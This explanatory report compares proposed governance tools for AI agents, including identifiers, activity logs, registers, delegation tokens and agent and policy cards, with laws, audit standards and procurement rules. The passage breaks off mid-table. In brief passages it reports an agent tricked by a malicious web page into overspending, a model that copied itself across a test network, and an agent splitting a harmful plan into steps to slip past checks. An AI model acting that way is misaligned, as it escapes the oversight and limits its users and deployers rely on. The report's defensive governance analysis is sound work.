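# Proposed governance tools for AI agents compared with laws, audit standards and procurement rules

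## How a proposal, a standard, a certificate, a contract term and a law differ

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. For example, a company might ask an agent to find a supplier, compare prices and place the order, and the agent would use search engines, spreadsheets and payment services to do so. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to govern such systems, including identifiers to distinguish agents, registers, activity logs, cards that describe what an agent may do, and voluntary frameworks. In this report, "governance construct" means any such document, identifier, register, procedure or technical control, whatever its legal force.

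Few of these tools are legal mandates, meaning enforceable duties that a statute, regulation or court order imposes. Many are not binding on anyone. Others have become conditions of sale or criteria that auditors check, and a company that adopts one may later have to answer for it in court. Lawyers and auditors worked out most of the relevant distinctions for ordinary products decades before anyone deployed an AI agent.

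### Why tools matter

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. NIST asked for comments only on systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and it excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously.

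Legislators have mostly not written their own definition of "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the term has no legal definition but says the EU AI Act's existing categories cover agents. Sellers, meanwhile, use the word freely. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that "agentic AI" now covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, so a buyer may end up with capabilities and risks that nobody accounted for.

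A chatbot's text affects the world through a person who reads it and can decline to act on it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that much AI regulation assumes this human intermediary, and that agents remove it. Their opening example is a small office shop that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the damage came from a series of prices and purchases, and checking any single sentence of Claude's output would have missed most of it.

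Good behaviour in conversation is also weak evidence of good behaviour with tools. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of twenty-four sources on agent evaluation and control, reports that models that refuse a harmful request in text do not reliably refuse it when making tool calls. One benchmark in the review put 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, and none scored above 60% for safety. Those agents are old by now, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores, but the case for testing actions separately from words does not depend on this benchmark.

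A human purchasing agent can be identified, and the law of agency determines when that person's acts bind the employer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an AI agent can produce the same legal consequences without the identity, accountability and enforcement arrangements developed for human agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to sanction AI systems directly, which it cannot do until it can tell them apart. This is a proposal for the future, and for now the duties and penalties fall on people and companies.

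### Five kinds of rule and five tests

A proposal, a standard, a certificate, a contract term and a law differ in who issues them, whom they bind, what triggers a duty, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

| | Who issued it | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A researcher, company or public body | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody, unless an adopter chooses to | Criticism at most |
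| Standard | Usually a standards body | Nobody, until a law, contract or buyer makes it binding | A firm's decision to follow it | The firm, or an assessor it hires | A failed assessment |
| Certificate | An independent certifier | The holder, towards the certifier | Applying for the certificate and keeping it | The certifier | Suspension or withdrawal |
| Contract term | The parties, often on the buyer's wording | The parties | Signature, or an event the contract names | The other party, or its auditor | Damages, termination, a lost sale |
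| Law | A legislature, regulator or court | Everyone in the class it covers | The facts it specifies | A regulator or court | Fines, orders, damages |

A document's official appearance doesn't reliably show where it belongs in the table. NIST's call for comments appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but bound nobody. A certificate differs from the other items because it records that somebody met a rule. It is itself a rule only in the loose sense that the holder must keep meeting the requirements or lose it.

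International trade law distinguishes standards from laws in much the same way. The US Commerce Department's *Trade Guide* explains that, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, technical regulations are mandatory government measures and standards are voluntary. The agreement's definition of a standard, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reprints, also requires approval by "a recognized body". Everyday usage is looser and includes any published set of requirements or guidance that stays voluntary until something else makes it binding. A specification that one company publishes on its website may therefore be a standard in the everyday sense but still a proposal under the agreement's definition.

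### Assurance, with a piece of electrical equipment

A standard, a certificate and a law can all apply to the same piece of electrical equipment in an American workplace. Private organisations such as ANSI and ASTM publish the test standards, which set the technical safety requirements. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, describes the later steps in its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*. A private laboratory tests the product against the standard and certifies it, and the manufacturer may then apply the laboratory's registered mark. The laboratory must be independent of manufacturers and employers, and it must carry out follow-up inspections of production. OSHA assesses each laboratory before recognising it, audits it regularly and requires it to apply for renewal every five years.

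OSHA's own rules require such approval for 39 types of product, and the legal duty falls on the employer who uses the equipment. An inspector who visits the workplace can check for the mark and penalise the employer if it is missing. OSHA has no authority here over the manufacturer, who seeks certification because customers need it. Whether certification is "mandatory" therefore depends on which party is meant.

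ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the international vocabulary for this work. *Conformity assessment* is the broadest term and covers any demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. EU product law uses the phrase more narrowly, for the procedure that a product must go through before sale. An *audit* is the process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against the specified requirements, which the parties must fix beforehand. An audit produces findings, while *attestation* is the separate step of issuing a statement that the requirements were met. An attestation is a *declaration* if the supplier issues it about its own product and a *certification* if an independent third party issues it. *Accreditation* is also a third-party statement, but it confirms the competence and impartiality of a laboratory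 or certifier. OSHA's recognition of laboratories serves a similar purpose.

Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, to mean an independent auditor's signed opinion on whether stated criteria were met. The SOC 2 reports that many software vendors show their customers are attestations in this sense, but a supplier's own declaration is not. The distinction also matters for product labels. OSHA describes the European CE mark as the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, and does not accept it in place of a recognised laboratory's mark.

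The NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) says that self-declaration generally suits cases where the risk from a faulty product is low, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take the product off the market. Most of what developers publish about their own agents is at best a self-declaration, and nobody has shown that those conditions hold for agents in general.

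The assurance a certificate provides depends on the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot certified to a standard that covers only the cord, which provides no confidence in the heating element. They also distinguish product certification from management-system certification, in which the certifier examines how an organisation runs its affairs within a stated scope. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, so a certificate against it is not a test result for any particular agent. Even a sound certificate is not a warranty. According to ISO/IEC's note to the definition of attestation, the assurance does not, of itself, provide "contractual or other legal guarantees".

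### Rules that software enforces and rules that courts enforce

Software can enforce a rule on an AI agent while it works, which is mostly not possible with electrical equipment. Suppose a company configures its purchasing agent so that any payment above €10,000 needs a manager's approval. If the control works, the agent cannot exceed the limit without that approval. But the limit is not itself a legal duty. The company can raise it at any time, and no supplier or regulator has grounds to complain unless a law or contract required it.

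A court's judgment binds the company whether or not any software implements it, and it typically comes long after the payment went out. So "the agent must not do this" can mean either that a program will stop the action or that somebody will be liable for it. A vendor that says its rules are "enforced" usually means that a program will stop the action, but a lawyer will tend to take it to mean that somebody will be liable.

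Koch and Wellbrock offer a way to decide which rules software can take on at all. They ask four yes-or-no questions about a rule. Can the system observe the relevant event before or at the moment of action (observability, *O*)? Is the rule crisp enough for a machine to apply (decidability, *D*)? Can the intervention come early enough to help without defeating the task (timeliness, *T*)? And could somebody reconstruct the evidence afterwards from logs, traces or signatures (attestability, *A*)? A rule *r* is a candidate for enforcement during operation if

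*O(r)* ∧ *D(r)* ∧ *T(r)*,

that is, if the first three answers are all yes. If any of them is no but *A(r)* is yes, the rule belongs mainly with auditors, who check it after the event. Rules that turn on contested values or context go to human judgement, and some can only shape the design of the system before anyone switches it on.

The €10,000 limit passes the test easily. A duty to treat customers fairly fails on decidability, as would many other legal duties, because legislators often use words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". Koch and Wellbrock call such requirements misplaced runtime rules rather than failed ones. This seems right, because forcing them into code produces an agent that blocks useful work and still sometimes breaks the law. The test has had little validation. It is based on existing literature, with no new experiments, and each yes or no is a judgement about a particular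 deployment.

Technical controls have value as evidence in court, but a company that relies on a control may have to show that it ran before the disputed action. Koch and Wellbrock note that benchmark scores often don't account for this problem.

### Six routes from voluntary to binding

A voluntary text can acquire legal force without a word of it changing.

A voluntary standard becomes binding most directly when a statute or regulation refers to it. In 2022 the US Congress passed Reese's Law to protect small children from swallowing button batteries, and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set federal requirements. CPSC's *Making Families Safer from Button Cell or Coin Battery Dangers* (2023) announced that the commission had adopted UL 4200A, a voluntary standard from the private safety organisation UL, as the mandatory rule. A battery compartment must now require either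 a tool or two independent, simultaneous hand movements to open.

Later editions of the standard can become law almost by default. Under the procedure in CPSC's *Notice of Availability and Request for Comment* (2026), once UL notifies the commission of a revision, the commission has 90 days to reject it on the ground that it does not improve safety. If the commission does not reject it, the new text takes effect as a federal safety rule 180 days after the notification. UL sent such a revision in August 2026. This procedure gives a private body considerable power. UL also keeps the copyright in the text, though anyone can read it free on UL's website.

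European product law often keeps technical standards voluntary but gives products that follow them a *presumption of conformity*. The legislature writes broad requirements, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to write a *harmonised standard* that fills in the detail. Under Article 12 of the Low Voltage Directive, electrical equipment that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the safety objectives the standard covers, once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The European Commission says manufacturers may use another technical solution to demonstrate compliance. In practice, this takes more proof than following the standard. The European Commission describes the same arrangement for medical devices, and the EU AI Act also uses it. The underlying legislation may change, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission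 has announced reviews of the EU's rules on standardisation, product conformity and market surveillance.

Contracts and negligence law can also give a voluntary standard legal effect. A South Carolina Supreme Court case about a playground accident, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), illustrates both. When the school district invited bids for new playground equipment, it required the equipment to meet CPSC guidelines and ASTM standards, both of them voluntary. A supplier who won a bid on those terms would have a contractual duty to comply, but only to the district and only for the equipment sold.

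In 1994 a nine-year-old girl slipped from a set of monkey bars and broke her leg. The bars were older equipment that no such purchase covered, and the school had altered them three years earlier. Her family sued for negligence. The trial judge kept the guidelines and standards from the jury because they were not binding and the district had never adopted them, and the jury found for the district. The Supreme Court held that excluding them was a mistake and upheld the order for a new trial. It ruled that industry safety standards are admissible to show what reasonable care requires, even without "the force of law". The district's existing use of the same texts to buy safe equipment counted against it. One judge dissented because nobody had shown that the guidelines applied to existing equipment.

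*Elledge* allowed the standards as evidence but did not make them binding. The National Recreation and Park Association's *Certified Playground Safety Inspector Accident Review* says the CPSC guidelines are not conclusive on the standard of care unless a local ordinance or state law adopts them. Many states and localities have referred to them in building codes and legislation, according to CPSC's *Public Playground Equipment*. The same guidelines may therefore be law in one town and only evidence in another. A company that applied a voluntary framework to only some of its AI agents could face the same argument as the school district.

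A statutory defence benefits businesses that follow a standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, chapter 1354 of the state's Revised Code, does not require any business to follow a cybersecurity framework. But a business sued in tort over a data breach for lacking reasonable security has an affirmative defence if it maintained and followed a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The business must plead and prove this. An exemption is stronger because the rule does not apply to the product at all. For example, the button-battery requirements do not apply to children's toys that comply with the separate federal toy standard. Some American state laws on AI include a statutory defence.

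The last route is a false claim to follow the voluntary text. Joining the US-EU Safe Harbor, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, was optional. In January 2014 the Federal Trade Commission announced settlements with twelve companies, including three American football teams and the file-sharing firm BitTorrent, over claims that their Safe Harbor certifications were current when they had lapsed. The commission relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general ban on deceptive commercial practices, and did not have to prove that any of the twelve had mishandled personal data. It can bring such a case even if no statute mentions the framework and no buyer asks for it. A developer that publishes a card stating that its agent follows a given standard has made the kind of claim that can support such a case.

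## 2023 to early 2025: proposed identifiers, activity logs and delegation records for agents

In December 2023 Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper on how to keep agents safe and accountable. It divides this work among the developer of the underlying AI model, the deployer who builds and runs an agent with it, and the user who gives the agent a task. One company can fill more than one role.

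The white paper suggests seven practices. The deployer or user should test whether the agent is reliable enough for the task. They should also limit what it can do, and the user should approve the most consequential actions, such as a large, irreversible payment. The developer should train the model to behave cautiously by default, for example by asking the user when instructions are unclear. Users should be able to see what the agent is doing and why. Since few people will read all of that, a deployer or user can have a second AI system monitor the agent. Investigators should be able to trace an agent's actions to a person, perhaps through an identifier similar to a business registration. The user should always be able to stop the agent, with the deployer or developer as a backstop.

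OpenAI offered these practices as a starting point and listed open questions under each. Other researchers soon developed monitoring and traceability into more detailed proposals.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Regulators often don't know who is using agents or for what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to find out: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

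An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The identifier could be a short line of text at the top of a request to a bank's software, or a hidden watermark on an image, though a determined user may be able to remove the watermark. It could also link to an "agent card" describing the agent, an idea others developed in 2025.

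In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. The deployer does not have to keep a record afterwards. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, which are much like the rules that pass Koch and Wellbrock's test for enforcement during operation. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, one agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but many doing so at once could overload a market.

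Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can investigate later. The deployer's log can help explain how the agent came to use a tool, while the tool provider's log shows more clearly what the tool then did. Logs may have to outlast the agent. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an agent recruits staff for a company over a long period, and any bias might become clear only when somebody compares many companies that use such agents. But business customers often want logs deleted quickly. When the paper came out, cloud companies were already selling access to language models with a promise not to log, which in Google's case meant deleting logs after 72 hours.

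All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users, because the agent's activity passes through the company's systems. But people can also run agents on their own or rented computers. For these cases, the authors suggest that cloud providers could ask large customers about their agents, and that banks and other services could refuse requests that lack an identifier.

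### What an agent ID contains and how to check it

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out the identifier in more detail. They assign the ID to an *instance*, which is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user, and compare the ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one.

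An ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, with the suggested form *system_identifier:instance_identifier*. The attributes are facts about the instance, or links to them. The suggested minimum is a document describing the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

The links between agents could help police investigate scam calls. Suppose a user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different AI companies, and each one telephones victims. If the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the police might be able to trace them anyway through IP addresses, so the ID would mainly save time. A user could also break the chain by copying text by hand from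 one agent to another.

The deployer issues the ID, because it runs the agent and usually knows when a new instance starts. It sends the ID with the agent's requests to outside services. A service can rely on the ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, the named issuer issued it, it belongs to the agent that presents it, and the issuer is trustworthy. Encrypting the connection prevents alteration. A digital signature shows who issued the ID, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output makes it hard for an impostor to reuse the ID for another agent.

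None of these techniques can show that the issuer is trustworthy, a problem the authors leave to others, or that the attributes are accurate. A signed ID is therefore still a self-declaration by the deployer. For example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the model, so a genuine ID could have linked to outdated information.

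### The wider case for infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes IDs in a longer list of *agent infrastructure*, meaning shared systems outside the agents themselves. The paper compares these systems to the traffic lights and roundabouts that society builds in addition to training drivers. Developers can train agents to behave well, but agents will also need this infrastructure.

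Some of this infrastructure would attribute an agent's actions to somebody. It includes agent IDs, certificates about an agent's properties, and "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company. Other parts would shape how agents interact with people and systems, such as separate channels for agent traffic, tools that let a person step in, and escrow-like devices that hold agents to their agreements. The rest would collect incident reports or undo an agent's actions after something goes wrong.

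IDs are harder to introduce voluntarily than undo functions, because a company that installs an undo function benefits even if nobody else does, while an ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Early mistakes can also last, as they have in BGP, the protocol internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic. BGP has no way to verify what providers announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, and adoption of a safer version of the protocol has been slow.

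Chan and colleagues also give a good reason to be careful with certificates, which is the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't. A certificate that is easy to get may appeal most to those who have trouble earning trust in other ways.

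Tools for dealing with harm have developed more slowly than tools for identifying agents and connecting them. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

### How a website can check an agent's authority

An agent's ID doesn't show that anyone has authorised it to spend money. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed adding proof of this authorisation by extending two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another. For example, an online calendar can read flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login, in which an identity provider such as Google confirms who the user is.

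These protocols fit agents badly without changes. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a developer who uses unmodified OAuth 2.0 for an agent must either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with very broad access. In the first case the website can't tell the agent from the user, and in the second the agent can do far more than its task requires.

South and colleagues use three tokens, which are small digital files that a website can verify.

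| Token | Who issues it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The identity provider | Who the user is | Whether the user has sent an agent |
| Agent-ID token | The identity provider, after the user or vendor registers the agent | Which agent this is, and what its registration says about it | Whether that information is correct, and whether the agent has any authority |
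| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | That this user authorised this agent, within stated limits and for a stated time | Whether a particular action is what the user wanted |

The delegation token contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, so no one can combine one user's permission with a different agent.

Suppose that Ana wants an agent to buy her a return flight to Lisbon for at most €300.

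1. Ana logs in with her identity provider, which issues her ID token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so automatically. The agent now has its own token.
3. She writes in ordinary language what the agent may do. A language model translates this into precise rules: one travel website, one purchase, no more than €300, valid until midnight. Ana checks the rules and signs the delegation token.
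4. The agent finds a flight for €280 and presents the tokens to the website. The website verifies them, makes sure that the permission has not expired and that Ana has not revoked it, and compares the purchase with the limits.
5. The website charges the card that Ana has already stored there, so the agent never sees the card number. It records the sale under the agent's ID.

If the flight costs €340, the website will refuse the sale, even if a malicious web page has tricked the agent into attempting it. This is a great advantage over telling the agent not to spend more than €300. But the protection depends on the website enforcing the limit, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party's failure to do so is a critical weakness. If Ana allows purchases on several websites, they would also need a shared record to enforce a total of €300, because each records only its own sales.

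The website's operator learns from the tokens that the customer is an AI agent, which agent it is, whom it works for and what it may do. Every check would still succeed if the agent booked a €280 flight for the wrong Friday, because the tokens don't show whether Ana wants the flight.

The tokens could still matter in a dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be responsible for something their agent did without their authorisation if a third party reasonably believed they had authorised it. South and colleagues hope that websites will rely less on appearances once they can check an agent's actual authority. Ana could use the token to show that a purchase for €340 exceeded her permission, and the website could use it to show that one for €280 did not. It remains uncertain how courts will apply agency law to AI.

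Engineers have since developed the idea further. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, each of which names the user and the agent separately. Under the proposed specification *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), when agents pass work to other agents, each agent in the chain "MUST" receive no more permission than the one before it had. The capital letters are a convention of technical standards and do not create a legal duty. In 2026, NIST also addressed agent identity in voluntary guidance.

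### From identifiers to registers

A register would keep information about agents in one place, so that a court or customer would not have to rely on what the agent presents. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) helped bring the idea into legal scholarship. Kolt argues that regulators need to see what agents do to find problems and to judge whether their own rules work. Agents are easier to monitor than human employees because their designers can make them record everything they do. Kolt's survey of possible measures covers the identifiers and logs described above and OpenAI's comparison with business registration.

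Kevin Werbach's 2026 law review article *Agents, Inc.*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises, proposes a three-level register of AI agents. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to cover harm, and a procedure for resolving disputes.

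*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a register of every agent that does anything consequential. Each entry would link the agent to an identified person or company and to documents that define its authority. Software would check each important action against those documents before the agent could proceed, whereas Werbach's scheme mainly deals with violations afterwards. The state would either run the register or accredit an independent body to do so. Participating businesses would turn away unregistered agents.

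The authors especially worry about agents that copy themselves. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers of a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivial. Nobody would be responsible for such an agent. A register couldn't stop it from infecting computers, but could make it harder for the agent to buy computing power or sell its work. The effect would depend on how many businesses take part, which is the authors' main argument for requiring registration early.

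### What legal force the authors wanted

Most of these authors did not ask for a law.

| Proposal | What it would introduce | What its authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's white paper | Seven practices | Voluntary practices, as a step towards an agreed baseline |
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Identifiers, monitoring, logs | More research and voluntary standards, perhaps laws later |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | An ID for each instance | Limited voluntary experiments, with legal requirements as an option for high-stakes services |
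| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Shared systems and protocols | Research and technical standards, with government help where the market falls short |
| South and colleagues | Three tokens | A technical standard |
| *Governing AI Agents* | Better visibility into agents | Action by both developers and regulators |
| Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* | A register with three levels | A law that rewards registration |
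| *Law at the Speed of AI* | A register linked to checks on each action | A legal mandate |

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for making agents visible, including identifiers that show which developer is accountable.

*Visibility into AI Agents* also suggests that courts and regulators could treat companies more leniently if they adopt its measures, as American health privacy law already does for some security practices. Ohio similarly gives a legal defence to businesses that follow a cybersecurity framework. Such leniency might persuade an established company that fears lawsuits to adopt the measures, but it would have little effect on scammers, who do not expect to be taken to court.

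### Privacy, forgery and power

An agent that handles much of a person's life leaves a detailed record of it. Governments could demand the logs, thieves could steal them, and advertisers could track an agent's ID across sites as they now track cookies. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that investigators should see only what they need. A regulator might routinely receive statistics but have to show a compelling reason to see a named user's records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could keep the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

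South and colleagues' scheme has a privacy problem, because the identity provider takes part in every login and can track an agent across websites. One remedy is to give the agent a different pseudonym on each site. Another is to use *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that a user can present without going through a central provider and can limit to selected facts. Both remedies have a drawback. One of the main reasons for having IDs was to let websites discover that the same agent had caused trouble on all of them, and this is hard if each site knows the agent by a different name.

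Criminals may steal IDs, borrow them or do without them. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user, and says that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. For agents without an ID, the paper proposes slower service rather than exclusion. But a website must first detect that its visitor is an agent, and the tests that websites use to distinguish people from software were already unreliable in 2024.

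People who run their own agents would need a simple way to get an ID. The paper points to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. A similar service for agents would remove a barrier for honest users. However, Let's Encrypt confirms only that someone controls a web address, not that they are honest, and an automatic ID for agents would probably have the same limitation.

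Whoever issues IDs or decides which ones to accept also gains power. If banks and shops deal only with agents from a few approved companies, users will have to accept those companies' terms, including any excessive logging. Large companies could refuse to recognise their competitors' IDs. To address this, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests starting with voluntary standards, funding free software that lets anyone add an identifier, and requiring identifiers only for risky services. A compulsory register would make the problem worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* requires the register to be independent of every company that builds or uses agents, but countries that adopted its design would still depend on whoever maintains the underlying protocols, currently the company Nooriam.

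*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a different safeguard for marketplaces and other groups that decide which agents to admit. Instead of taking the operator's word, members could use published data to recalculate whether the group's conditions hold, such as having enough independent members and letting none of them control too many votes. The scheme is optional and the operator could still exclude anyone, so its main benefit is that members could catch an operator breaking its own rules. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run a credential system for agents since March 2026, and Kroehl acknowledges that a single organisation still operates the system's registry.

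In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) doubts that the agent is the right thing to govern. A doctor prescribing a controlled drug needs a valid licence and other evidence, but the hospital does not monitor the doctor's thoughts. Under this proposal, an agent must declare a high-risk action and then collect signed statements from independent sources before taking it. To release new software, for example, it would need confirmation that the tests passed, two people approved the code and a security scan found no serious flaws. The statements apply only to that action and soon expire. The agent can't forge them because it does not have the sources' signing keys.

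This removes much of the need to trust the agent, but someone still has to decide which actions are risky and what evidence to require. A source may also sign a false statement, and an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that are each acceptable. The scheme would have kept Ana from flying on the wrong Friday only if someone had made the date one of the conditions.

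## 2025: proposed agent cards, policy cards and autonomy certificates

An agent's identifier is of little use unless it leads to information about the agent. In 2025 several groups proposed formats for that information, most of them called "cards" after the model cards in which developers describe a trained AI model. The cards serve different purposes. An A2A Agent Card describes how other software can send a task to an agent. The agent card that corporate governance staff ask for would show managers who owns an agent and what it can access. A Policy Card sets out what an agent may do. Researchers also proposed autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state how independently an agent acts.

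### The A2A Agent Card

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one organisation's agent could hand a task to another's. For example, a travel-planning agent that needs a driving route to an airport fetches a routing agent's Agent Card, reads the description with its language model, and decides whether to send the task, often without any person seeing the card. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The card doesn't reveal that agent's model, tools, memory or plans.

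Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, list fourteen fields in version 1.0 of the card. Eight are mandatory.

| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| name, description, version | Required | What the agent is, mostly in ordinary language |
| supportedInterfaces | Required | The addresses where the agent accepts tasks, in order of preference |
| capabilities | Required | Optional protocol functions the agent offers, such as live progress updates |
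| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Required | The formats it accepts and returns |
| skills | Required | The tasks it can do, with descriptions and sometimes sample requests |
| provider | Optional | The organisation that publishes the agent |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | Optional | How a client must log in |
| signatures | Optional | Digital signatures over the card |
| documentationUrl, iconUrl | Optional | Links to documentation and a logo |

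A valid card therefore does not have to name the company behind the agent. The format also has no field for safety tests, approved uses or legal duties. That is reasonable for a document meant to connect software, but it makes the card less useful to a regulator.

The publisher puts the card at a fixed path on its own domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* named the file agent.json in 2025, and the project renamed it that July. A client can also get a card from a catalogue or its own settings, but Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide that no standard registry exists.

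Software can test some of the card's content. For example, if the card does not list support for push notifications, the agent must return a specific error when a client requests them. Skills are described much more loosely, through names, tags and examples, so the client must use its own model or rules to decide whether "handles customer payments" includes refunds.

To sign a card, the publisher first converts it to a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same string of characters. The publisher then signs that string with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the publisher's public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify any signature they find.

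The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, advertises signed cards for "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare's guide, on the foundation's website, describes them more cautiously. The client must still decide whether to trust the signer, as with a signed agent ID. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also warn that a correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims.

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A also does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations. If the routing agent sends the traveller to the wrong airport, the card shows what its publisher advertised, but the parties will need a contract or the general law to decide who pays.

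### The agent card that managers want

A company's managers may not know which agents their staff have built. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. Some companies that had given employees simple tools for building agents ended up with thousands of agents, many of them unmonitored.

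The interviewees were particularly worried about inherited permissions. An agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it. One healthcare practitioner described how an employee allowed to see patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent.

Nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory of agents before anything else. They also wanted a card for each agent, which Elsayed and Jones compare to a nutrition label. It would give:

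- the agent's owner or deployer, and its developer
- a risk assessment
- the tools and other agents it interacts with
- its inputs, outputs, direct abilities and expected behaviour
- its level of autonomy, for example task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous
- evidence of least privilege, meaning evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs.

An A2A card would list the agent's abilities and formats but little else. An auditor would probably find the evidence of least privilege the most useful entry, because they could compare it with the permissions the company's systems actually grant.

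The evidence of demand for this card comes from the ten interviews. The survey results in the paper concern other measures. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails the same rating. Elsayed and Jones designed a sample card for a security-monitoring agent but didn't test whether managers make better decisions with it.

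They recommend that governance platforms fill in the cards automatically from the systems that run the agents. Both work for Credo AI, which sells such a platform, so they have an interest in recommending this. The recommendation is still sensible, because employees who build agents in an afternoon are unlikely to keep thousands of documents up to date by hand.

### What a Policy Card contains

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposed a file of rules for an agent to follow, whereas the cards above describe the agent. Each policy card applies to one agent in one setting, so a bank and a hospital could use the same model with different cards. Compliance specialists would write the rules and engineers would make the system follow them. Anyone may use the format for free.

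A card has ten main sections. Mavračić links them to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the parts of the EU AI Act on technical documentation (Annex IV) and monitoring after sale (Article 72).

| Section | Content | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 clause | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meta | Name, version, owner, dates | GOVERN 1 | 4, 5 | Annex IV(1) |
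| scope | Application, people affected, jurisdictions | MAP 1 | 4 | Annex IV(1) |
| applicable_policies | Relevant laws, standards and internal policies | GOVERN 1 | 6 | Annex IV(7) |
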